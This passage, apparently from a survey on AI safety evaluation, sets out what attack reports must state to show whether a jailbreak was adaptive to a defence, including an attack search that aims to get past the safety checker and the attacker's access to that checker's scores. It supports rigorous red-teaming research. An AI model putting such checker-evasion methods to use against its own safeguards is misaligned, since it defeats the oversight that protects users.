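For *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recorded each attack result with the target model, the scorer, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. They recorded each defence result with its cost in usefulness. Where these details were missing, they drew only a narrower, qualitative conclusion from the study. To judge whether an attack was adaptive, a reader also needs to know how the testers designed it. The minimum is:

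- the exact version of the defence, including the checker's prompt and threshold, and whether the testers built the attack after fixing them;
- what the attacker knew, and whether the attacker had the weights, the checker's scores or only the final replies;
- what the search tried to achieve, and whether this included getting past the checker;
- which model did the attacking, how many queries it made on the pipeline and on any copies or other models, and how success rose with the number of tries;
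- which attacks failed, what the testers learned from the failures and how they changed the method;
- the results of the control experiments, including the generator alone and the same joint attack on a weak checker;
- the definition of success, the scorer, and its errors on human-labelled outputs from this test;
- the number of successes and trials per attempt and per target, with a target counted as beaten if any attack beat it, and an interval that allows for clustering and repeated runs;
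- the share of harmless requests blocked and ordinary tasks completed at the same threshold.

If a report doesn't state the aim of the search or how the testers changed their attacks after failures, readers can't tell whether the attack was tailored to the defence. They should then treat a low success rate as the result of a non-adaptive test.
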